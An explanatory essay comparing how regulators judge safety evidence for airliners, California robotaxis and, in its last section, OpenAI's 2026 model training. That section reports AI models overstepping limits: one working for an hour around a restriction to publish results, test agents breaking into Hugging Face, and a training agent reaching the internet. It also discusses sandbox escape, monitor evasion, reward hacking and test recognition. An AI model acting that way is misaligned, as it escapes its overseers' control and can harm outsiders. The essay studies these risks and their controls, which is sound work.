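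The two crashes killed 346 people, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA still maintained that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two flights had failed in similar ways. The grounding lasted until November 2020. Boeing revised the software to compare two sensors and limited how often the software could act. Khaleej Times reports that, much later, the FAA required an improved sensor system on the MAX 10, and that airlines will fit it to the existing fleet over the coming years.

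### When to stop a fleet

Airlines can ground an aircraft by the next morning, so regulators have a physical means of halting operation that the Bureau of Reclamation lacked at Teton. But in January 2013 and again in 2018, regulators had not settled what evidence would lead them to ground an aircraft. Each time, they investigated after one serious event and grounded the aircraft after a second.

Boeing's estimate could have been used to set a rule for grounding the 787. If cells vented once in 10 million hours, the chance of even one failure in the first 52,000 hours was about half of one percent, so the Boston fire was strong evidence against the estimate before anyone knew the fire's cause. A regulator could decide in advance that after a failure this improbable, it will reject the maker's estimate and ground the fleet until someone has a better one. An airliner has many parts, each with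 its own estimate, so some would trigger such a rule by chance, which is a reason to reserve it for failures that could kill people.

Crashes are a poor trigger because they are rare and the first one comes too late for those on board. Near misses come sooner. The Lion Air aircraft had the same MCAS fault on its previous flight, and that crew regained control and landed, but nobody connected the fault with MCAS in time. A rule based on near misses works only if crews know what to report, airlines pass it on quickly, and someone at the maker or regulator is responsible for recognising the pattern.

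Regulators also need to decide who has to prove what after the trigger. In March 2019 the FAA wanted data linking the two crashes before it would ground the MAX, while other regulators wanted data showing the crashes were unrelated before they would let it fly. Both policies make sense, but the second protects passengers while nobody knows whether the crashes are linked, which is usually the case in the first days after a crash. Grounding can also put people at risk, since stranded passengers may travel by car, which is more dangerous than flying on a typical airliner, but this argument is much weaker when regulators don't know whether the airliner in question is as safe as a typical one.

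If a fleet keeps flying under a temporary measure, someone should test the measure and give it an expiry date. After Lion Air, the FAA relied on a page of instructions, but neither it nor Boeing had shown that ordinary crews could follow them at high speed with several alarms sounding. A fixed date would have forced a new decision when the software ran late. The same applies to the terms for returning a fleet to service. Before the 787 returned, Boeing had to show that the aircraft could survive a battery failure. This was a more useful test than identifying the exact cause of the two earlier failures. Investigators never established for certain what started the short circuit in Boston.

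All this is easier to agree on while the fleet is small, because each delivery increases both the number of people a fault could harm and the cost of grounding the fleet to look for it. Only six 787s were flying for a US airline when the FAA grounded the type. By March 2019, airlines around the world had nearly 400 MAXs and thousands more on order.

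## Driverless cars: permits by stage and what accident-free miles prove

The FAA must approve the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers on it, but American cars need no such approval. Manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and seat belts but barely address how software should drive. The states decide whether a car with nobody at the wheel may use their roads, and California grants that permission in stages. Companies therefore collect much of their evidence on public streets, where pedestrians and other drivers are exposed to the risk without having chosen to use the system. At each stage, somebody has to judge how much the miles already driven show about the safety of future miles.

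### From a safety driver to a paying passenger

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers as a service.

A company starts by testing with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel ready to take over. It must train these drivers, report collisions and prove it could pay $5 million in damages. It claims very little about the software at this stage because the safety driver is there to correct it.

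To test without a driver, the company must certify that the car can drive itself in a stated set of conditions. It must also keep a communication link with the car and give the emergency services a plan for dealing with it. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, received the first of these permits in October 2018. Stumpf (2018), in *Waymo Issued California's First Permit to Test Driverless Cars on Public Roads*, reports that the cars could drive in five towns around Palo Alto, by day or night, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, and in weather no worse than fog and light rain. Waymo's testing team were to be the first riders.

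The next permit is for deployment, which means use by the public. To get it, the company must certify that it has tested the cars and is satisfied that they are safe on public roads in the conditions it names.

Paid rides also need the CPUC's permission. Its pilot permits allow free rides and its deployment permits allow fares, and both types come in versions with and without a safety driver. A company that wants to charge for driverless rides must already hold the DMV's deployment permit and give the CPUC a plan for protecting passengers. It may need both agencies' approval again to expand its area. When the DMV enlarged Waymo's territory in November 2025 to cover the whole Bay Area and most of Southern California, Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to carry passengers in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

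### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through the same stages. By the summer of 2023 it could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but only at night and in part of the city. On 10 August the CPUC voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The city's fire chief had objected that the cars kept blocking fire engines and driving into emergency scenes. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, voted in favour. He accepted that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he believed they could make the roads safer.

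A week later, a Cruise car with a passenger on board collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began a routine pullover while she was still underneath, dragging her 20 feet (The Verge, *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*). She survived with serious injuries.

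The next day, Cruise staff met officials from the DMV, the city and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. Many people at Cruise already knew about the dragging, but nobody from the company described it at these meetings. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to show a video without describing the dragging themselves, and that a poor internet connection had disrupted the playback in some of the meetings. The DMV said it had seen the video only up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and the CPUC on 19 October. NHTSA had the video sooner, but Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports to the agency.

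On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing because it found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Two days later the company stopped its driverless service in other states, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change what they did after a collision.

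In 2024, Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete reports, and a $500,000 fine in a criminal case over a false report. These penalties were small for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Losing the permits did much more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Cruise had driven about five million driverless miles before the accident, by its own count. Those miles gave little evidence of what a car would do with a person trapped underneath it, because that situation is rare. The regulators could learn about the fault only from the accident, and only if Cruise told them what had happened. The regulator at each permit stage depends heavily on the developer's reports, so when it finds that a developer has left out bad news, it has reason to doubt the favorable results the developer did report.

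### The rules of 2026

The California DMV published a draft of new rules in April 2025. The final version was approved on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The new rules do not change the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis, which still apply (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

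A company must now drive a minimum distance at each stage of testing, 50,000 miles for an ordinary car. Its applications must also include a "comprehensive description" of its safety case, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The DMV reviews the safety case and may consult outside experts. The regulator can now see the company's reasoning and object to it, instead of relying on the company's statement that it is satisfied.

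Several other changes address complaints from San Francisco. Emergency officials can electronically order a company to clear an area, and its cars must leave within two minutes. Police can also send the manufacturer a notice when a car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if there was danger to others. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* recounts that before this change, officers in San Bruno stopped a driverless car for an illegal U-turn but had nobody to cite under state law. The DMV can also restrict part of a company's operations without suspending its permit.

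Trucks over 10,000 pounds can now get permits through the same stages, but their makers need 500,000 miles of testing, including 100,000 in California, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak got the first truck permits in August 2026, a few days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

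### Why 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Suppose deaths occur at a constant average rate of r per mile and one does not make another more likely. Then:

chance of no deaths in n miles = e^(−r × n)

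To find the 95 percent upper limit on the rate, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for r:

r = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were any higher, the cars would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. (This does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the limit. That would also depend on what one believed before the test.)

Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurred along the way, the same kind of calculation would require about 435 million miles. Strigini (2021) repeats the 275 million miles and 12.5 years in a talk and concludes that assessors also have to use whatever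 they knew about the car before the driving started.

California's minimum of 50,000 miles is about a 5,500th of 275 million. It provides more evidence about injuries, which are much more common than deaths, but still not a lot. If a car completes 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper limit on its injury-crash rate is 60 per million miles. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in its cities at 3.77, about a sixteenth of that limit. An average human driver would have roughly an 83 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The requirement will catch a very bad system but can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one, so the DMV has to rely much more on the safety case.

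A larger fleet accumulates the miles sooner. Waymo now has nearly 4,000 cars, and its latest safety report covers about 50 million more miles than the one before, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). If those reports are three months apart, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. It can do so only because Waymo already sells more than 500,000 rides a week. A company that collects evidence this way exposes the public to the risk before it has the evidence to assess that risk.

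### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo analyses its own record and publishes the data. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 percent fewer with any injury. The figures for human drivers come from police reports of crashes on surface streets in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most.

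The differences behind these percentages are far too large to be luck. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo's cars had 3. For crashes with any injury, the figures are about 1,020 and 183. But at Kalra and Paddock's rate, one would expect only three deaths in 271 million miles, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to report on deaths separately. The total is very close to 275 million miles, but those miles weren't free of deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver crashed into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and somebody in another car died. Waymo was hardly to blame, but the 3/n calculation works only with a count of zero or a defensible rule for leaving such deaths out.

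The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over about 50 million Waymo miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, very close to Waymo's own result. Crashes serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police were 68 percent less frequent, at 1.28 per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The researchers had to judge which crashes met that standard, because companies must report even minor contacts to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report them at all. They counted only 22 percent of 736 crashes. They also relied on Waymo for the mileage.

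The results differed considerably between cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers. In Austin, it found a rate 4 percent higher, from a small sample. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures may be right, because they count different kinds of crashes, but they would give different impressions to someone deciding whether to let Waymo expand.

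Critics object that the human baseline includes old cars and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage may come mostly from automatic emergency braking, which many new cars have anyway. Waymo has a fairly good answer. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than recent models. If new equipment explained most of the advantage, the second figure should have been much lower.

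A better objection is that averages can hide particular faults. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such summaries can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases, according to Infobae. Two Waymo recalls involved faults of this kind. In December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 cars after some drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. It also recalled more than 3,000 over software that let some drive into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A car can drive past many stopped school buses before it hits a child, and crash figures don't reveal the fault until then.

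Before Waymo releases each new version of its software, it makes a safety case claiming that its cars are safe enough. Afterwards, it uses the crash data to check whether its methods worked, but it doesn't claim that the comparison shows the cars are safe enough.

### Building confidence in short stages

A company at an early stage has much less evidence than Waymo. If its fleet has driven 10 million miles without a death, the 95 percent upper limit is 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. That evidence doesn't show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. But the company may only want to drive another million miles, and it is easier to draw a useful conclusion about those.

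One way is to begin with a flat prior, which means treating every possible death rate as equally likely before the test. After n miles without a death, the probability attached to each rate r is proportional to e^(−r × n), so high rates become unlikely. Averaging the chance of no deaths in the next m miles over all the rates gives:

chance of no deaths in the next m miles = n ÷ (n + m)

The chance of driving the next million miles without a death is 10/11, or about 91 percent. The remaining 9 percent chance of a death is more than eight times the risk with average human drivers. To limit that chance to 1 percent in the next stage, the company could drive only 100,000 miles.

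Dividing the driving into stages does not reduce the risk by itself. The chance of getting through ten stages of a million miles without a death is:

10/11 × 11/12 × … × 19/20 = 1/2

A single stage of 10 million miles has the same chance. Stages help because people can stop between them and fix the problems they found, provided they decided beforehand what would make them stop.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, offer a more careful way to choose the length of a stage. In the basic version of their method, an assessor has to supply one number, P, the probability that the car has no fault that could cause the kind of accident in question. Since the assessor has no good grounds for saying how bad any faults would be, the method assumes the worst. Written in miles:

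chance of no accident in the next m miles ≥ the smallest value, over all r, of [P + (1 − P) × e^(−r × (n + m))] ÷ [P + (1 − P) × e^(−r × n)]

The numerator is the chance of driving both the past and the future miles without an accident, and the denominator is the chance of driving the past miles without one. A car with a very dangerous fault would probably have crashed already, and a car with an extremely rare fault will probably get through the next stage too. The worst case is a fault between these extremes, just rare enough to have gone unnoticed so far.

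Suppose P is 90 percent. After 10 million miles without an accident, the chance of driving another 10 million without one is at least 97 percent, compared with 50 percent under the flat prior. With a 1 percent limit on the risk of an accident, the next stage could be about 2.9 million miles. Bishop and colleagues call this distance the "confidence horizon", and it grows in proportion to the distance already driven safely.

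A bigger fleet reaches the mileage horizon sooner. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 48 days to cover 2.9 million miles, while Waymo's fleet would take less than a week. A company can therefore stay within a number of miles judged safe and still have almost no time to examine what happened. Bishop and colleagues suggest that the decision maker control how fast the fleet grows so that the risk stays within the chosen limit.

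Most of this depends on P. Before the first mile, the formula guarantees only a 90 percent chance of avoiding an accident, so the company needs another reason to begin, such as a safety driver. It also needs a reason to believe the 90 percent figure. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that in the past engineers generally could not show that complex software was free of faults, and that machine learning undermines the established ways of checking it. They expect confidence to be easiest to build for a system such as a self-driving truck in an open-face mine, which has a limited task in a protected place, and hardest for a car that millions of people will drive on ordinary roads.

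An assessor could start from a less extreme belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target of one death per 100 million miles. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, would then be enough for 95 percent confidence that the cars meet the target. The assessor still needs a lot of confidence before the driving starts, and simulation can supply some of it. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and found that in simulation its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But engineers can only reconstruct crashes that human drivers have had, so this method misses errors that no human driver would make, such as pulling over as the Cruise car did.

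If an accident turns out to come from a fault in the software, the claim that that version had no such fault was false, and the argument for it fails. The company can repair the fault, but it then needs a new value of P for the repaired version, and the old miles were driven with different software.

### When the software or the roads change

Developers change their software constantly, and every expansion brings new roads. No company would ever have much evidence if regulators counted only the miles driven by the current version in the current place, but counting every mile equally would let a company test on easy roads and release on hard ones. Waymo's comparison with human drivers pools the miles from all its software versions. This is a reasonable way to measure the effect of its service so far, but it gives weaker evidence about how safe the next version will be.

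Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for an approach in between. In their example, a car has driven through autumn and winter in one city, and an assessor wants to know how safe it will be in spring and summer with the same software. The assessor is 90 percent confident that the car will be at least as safe then, because there will be less rain and darkness. The assessor also starts with 80 percent confidence, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one in 10,000 traffic scenarios.

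In one example, the target is at most one failure in 1,000 scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4 percent confident that the car meets it. Adding 1,000 earlier winter scenarios, also without a failure, raises this to about 89.9 percent, but about 120 more summer scenarios would do the same. More winter driving would help less and less, because the assessor's starting beliefs and the chosen failure thresholds limit how much confidence it can add.

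This is a favourable case, since the new conditions are probably easier. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for future work. Those could be harder to assess because a repair may introduce a new fault, and the developer can't look up how often that happens the way it can look up rainfall. California's truck rule deals with new roads more crudely, by requiring at least a fifth of the test miles to be driven in the state.

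Waymo's expansion onto freeways was, in at least some respects, a move from easier conditions to harder ones. In March 2024 the CPUC allowed it to carry passengers on highways around Los Angeles and San Francisco. A Waymo spokesperson said the company had "no immediate plans" to do so, and it didn't start until November 2025. By then its cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a driver, mostly on surface streets.

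In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars began driving into freeway lanes that work crews had closed. Waymo described more than a dozen such incidents to the federal regulator, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). The company stopped its freeway service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It returned to the freeways in July with updated software, and in August it expanded its service in the Bay Area, Sacramento and San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

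The changes did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation or testing on all California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the Route 101 construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and also suspended freeway service in other states.

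Waymo's answer is accurate but does little to weaken the DMV's case. Its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets and counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo car. If a car passes a road crew at high speed and misses everyone, the comparison records only crash-free miles. The DMV acted on near misses. Because it could restrict freeway driving alone, Waymo's cars kept running on surface streets, where the evidence for their safety is much better.

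The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Miles are a poor measure of this ability, because a car can drive for a long time without encountering a closed lane. The 3/n rule works just as well with closures instead of miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in a thousand, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake, all with the same software or with a good argument for combining results from different versions. It can set up some of these encounters on a test track. For others, it has gone back to the first stage of testing on freeways, with a trained specialist at the wheel who can brake if the software does not.

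## AI models in training and internal use: OpenAI in 2026

California lets a driverless car onto public roads only with a permit, and at first only with a safety driver. By contrast, an AI model can affect outsiders while its developer is still training it, before anyone outside the company has approved it. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, twice paused training of its most advanced models because it doubted that its controls were good enough. Each time it had to decide what evidence would justify resuming.

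### How a model can do harm before release

Developers do much of a model's later training by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a program called a grader scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Many tasks need tools, so the developer lets the model run code or search for information. Engineers call a model that works through many steps in this way an agent. They run it in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, but a sandbox can have gaps. The model is therefore already acting while the developer is still making it, whereas the builders of a reactor finish the plant before they load fuel.

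Testing can be more dangerous than ordinary use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that evaluators often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the released version's guardrails. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI tools, during a test of their hacking ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a plane on a test flight crashing into people who were never passengers.

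Staff also give unreleased models real work. In the spring of 2026, one such model at OpenAI posted its results on a public website despite instructions to keep them private. OpenAI wrote in a post on long-running models that the model spent an hour getting past the restriction, while earlier models had given up. The fact that a restriction held for one model is therefore weak evidence that it will hold for the next. OpenAI also concluded that checking actions one at a time is no longer enough when a model works for hours or days, because reviewers need to see where the whole series is heading. It withdrew the model, improved the safeguards and returned the model to internal use, but did not disclose the incident for at least ten weeks.

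Models now write a large share of the code developers use to build the next models, so a faulty or badly motivated one could do harm that is much harder to notice, such as hiding an inconvenient result or misleading researchers. Models can also be stolen. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, warned that merely storing a powerful model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, could be an unacceptable security risk. METR wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and test for dangerous ones earlier, instead of treating every unreleased model as safe.

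### The rule OpenAI had written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already covered part of this problem. It applies to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area OpenAI set two thresholds for "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm. OpenAI must then have security controls while developing the model and adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

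The division between the two levels is less sharp for hacking. A model at the High level for hacking needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour its developer did not intend, before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. OpenAI's stated reason in the framework is that such a model might get past the sandboxing and monitoring it uses to manage all its other risks.

In 2025, OpenAI did not specify what safeguards would be sufficient at the Critical level, but it promised to halt further development until it had. This commits the company to stop, but it also means the company writes the standard when it already has a valuable, half-finished model. The owners of Vogtle 3 had their acceptance criteria before they built the reactor, even though the NRC later amended them. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of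 company leaders, recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### August: the largest run waits

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that after this finding and the July incident, the company paused for two weeks the RL training of the latest models it meant to deploy. During the pause it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer because OpenAI first wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended. In the meantime, staff trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether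 the safeguards worked.

Using small training runs to decide about a large one is a sensible form of staging, but the large run may produce a skill, or a degree of persistence, that none of the small ones did.

OpenAI also set a rule for stopping. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, a question the FAA had not settled before the 737 MAX crashes. But an hour is still a long time for software, and the model that posted its results in the spring had needed only about that long. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing it covers. Many of OpenAI's research workloads stayed paused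 until engineers could move them to better-protected environments.

### September: an assumption fails

On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the internet, which it was not supposed to be able to do. It was looking for a fact, its permitted search tool had returned nothing useful, and it ended up asking a public chatbot questions. As far as is known, this hurt nobody.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes a report in which OpenAI admitted that its safety case for the run "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did alert a human reviewer, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped. Someone stopped it by hand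 about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times the half-hour that OpenAI had allowed in August.

After stopping the run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. OpenAI added two independent controls, either of which would have blocked the agent. It did not say how much red-teaming would be enough, and it decided for itself when it had met the conditions.

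The safety case was modestly useful here because OpenAI had written the assumption down, so everyone could see that the argument for the run no longer held. The 787's battery assessment never plainly stated its most important assumption, so Boeing's reviewers had less chance of noticing the weak point.

OpenAI also decided never to resume training that model, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". The model had engaged in the behaviour despite the penalty, so a correct penalty is poor evidence that a model has learned to avoid what is penalised. Abandoning the model also counts somewhat against Justice Douglas's fear that nobody will write off what they have already built. However, OpenAI has not published what the run cost, and it could train another model, while the owners of Fermi 1 had only one reactor.

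### A safety case for continuing to train

On 29 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed guidelines for RL training across the industry. Under these guidelines, a developer should be able to make a safety case for a frontier run before continuing it. The Indian Express describes three pillars: alignment training, containment and monitoring.

Alignment training is meant to make the model less likely to misbehave. Developers should use AI agents and human reviewers to find and remove tasks in which a model can earn a high score through an unintended shortcut, known as reward hacking. Graders should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a threshold at which this blocks further progress, since good behaviour in a recognised test may be weak evidence of good behaviour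 elsewhere. The automated grader should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If it did, training might teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning while doing the same things as before, and people monitoring that reasoning would no longer be warned of misbehaviour.

OpenAI recommends testing containment by using checkpoints from a training run to attack the sandboxes meant to hold that run, after a safety analysis. This is the most realistic test available, but it carries some of the risk it is meant to reduce. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Monitoring, the third pillar, should be tuned to miss as little as possible, even if that means more false alarms. A serious alert should reach someone on call and automatically pause the run, the step that had failed nine days earlier.

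The three pillars support one another only if they fail separately. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in one task out of 1,000, the sandbox fails to stop one attempt in 100, and the monitors miss one escape in 100. Then:

chance of an undetected escape per task = 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

These figures are invented, and multiplying them needs the same caution as the calculation for two aircraft engines. A model skilled enough to find gaps in a sandbox may also be better at avoiding the monitors, and a model that recognises tests may therefore look both aligned and harmless. A large run also includes a great many tasks.

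The guidelines cover RL training but not internal use or release. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards". It doubted that developers could make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. This is candid and probably right, but it leaves the status of a safety case unclear. A regulator can refuse to let a reactor start if its safety report is inadequate, but if a safety case is an aspiration, a developer with an inadequate one can carry on and promise to improve it.

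### Three stages with a review between them

OpenAI set out a fuller scheme in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The scheme divides a model's life into three stages: research in sandboxes, internal deployment, and external deployment, which means release. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards.

OpenAI relies on different protections as a model moves from training to internal use. During training it has little assurance that the model is aligned, so it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and isolates them at several levels, the outermost of which cuts a whole computing cluster off from the internet. It also has its strongest models try to break out. Later it has to remove these barriers, because a model that cannot reach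 anything is of little use to the staff. According to ITHome, employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. From then on, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, backed by monitoring and system-level controls.

Moving a model from research to internal deployment therefore resembles flying an airliner three hours from the nearest airport. If the evidence about alignment is wrong, much less protects other people's systems from the model. The review before internal use is therefore at least as important as the review before release, although the public hears about the release review much more often. OpenAI cites its pauses in training and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as signs that it is willing to wait.

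The Control Room system can now cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The Bureau of Reclamation had no comparable system at Teton. But the delay in September came largely from people being unsure whether to stop. A faster shutoff doesn't help with that unless the rule for using it is clear. Reviews between stages also don't settle whether a company should begin a training run.

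The reviews are internal. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee. This wording does not specify which determinations receive this review or oversight.

### The embedded assessors

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess both models and the training process, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would be free to publish, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,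 promised to adopt evaluators with employee-level access too.

OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only while accompanied and on OpenAI's devices. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected the safeguards it was using, but the researchers have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

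On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The newsletter thezvi sets out the terms. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that models do not try to do so when put through demanding tests, that they have not tried during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and both sides plan a follow-up in early 2027. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

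Apollo's claims resemble the outline of a safety case, and outsiders will test them, which is a considerable advance. Apollo's publication terms are also better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. Apollo can publish conclusions based on what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that. Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company.

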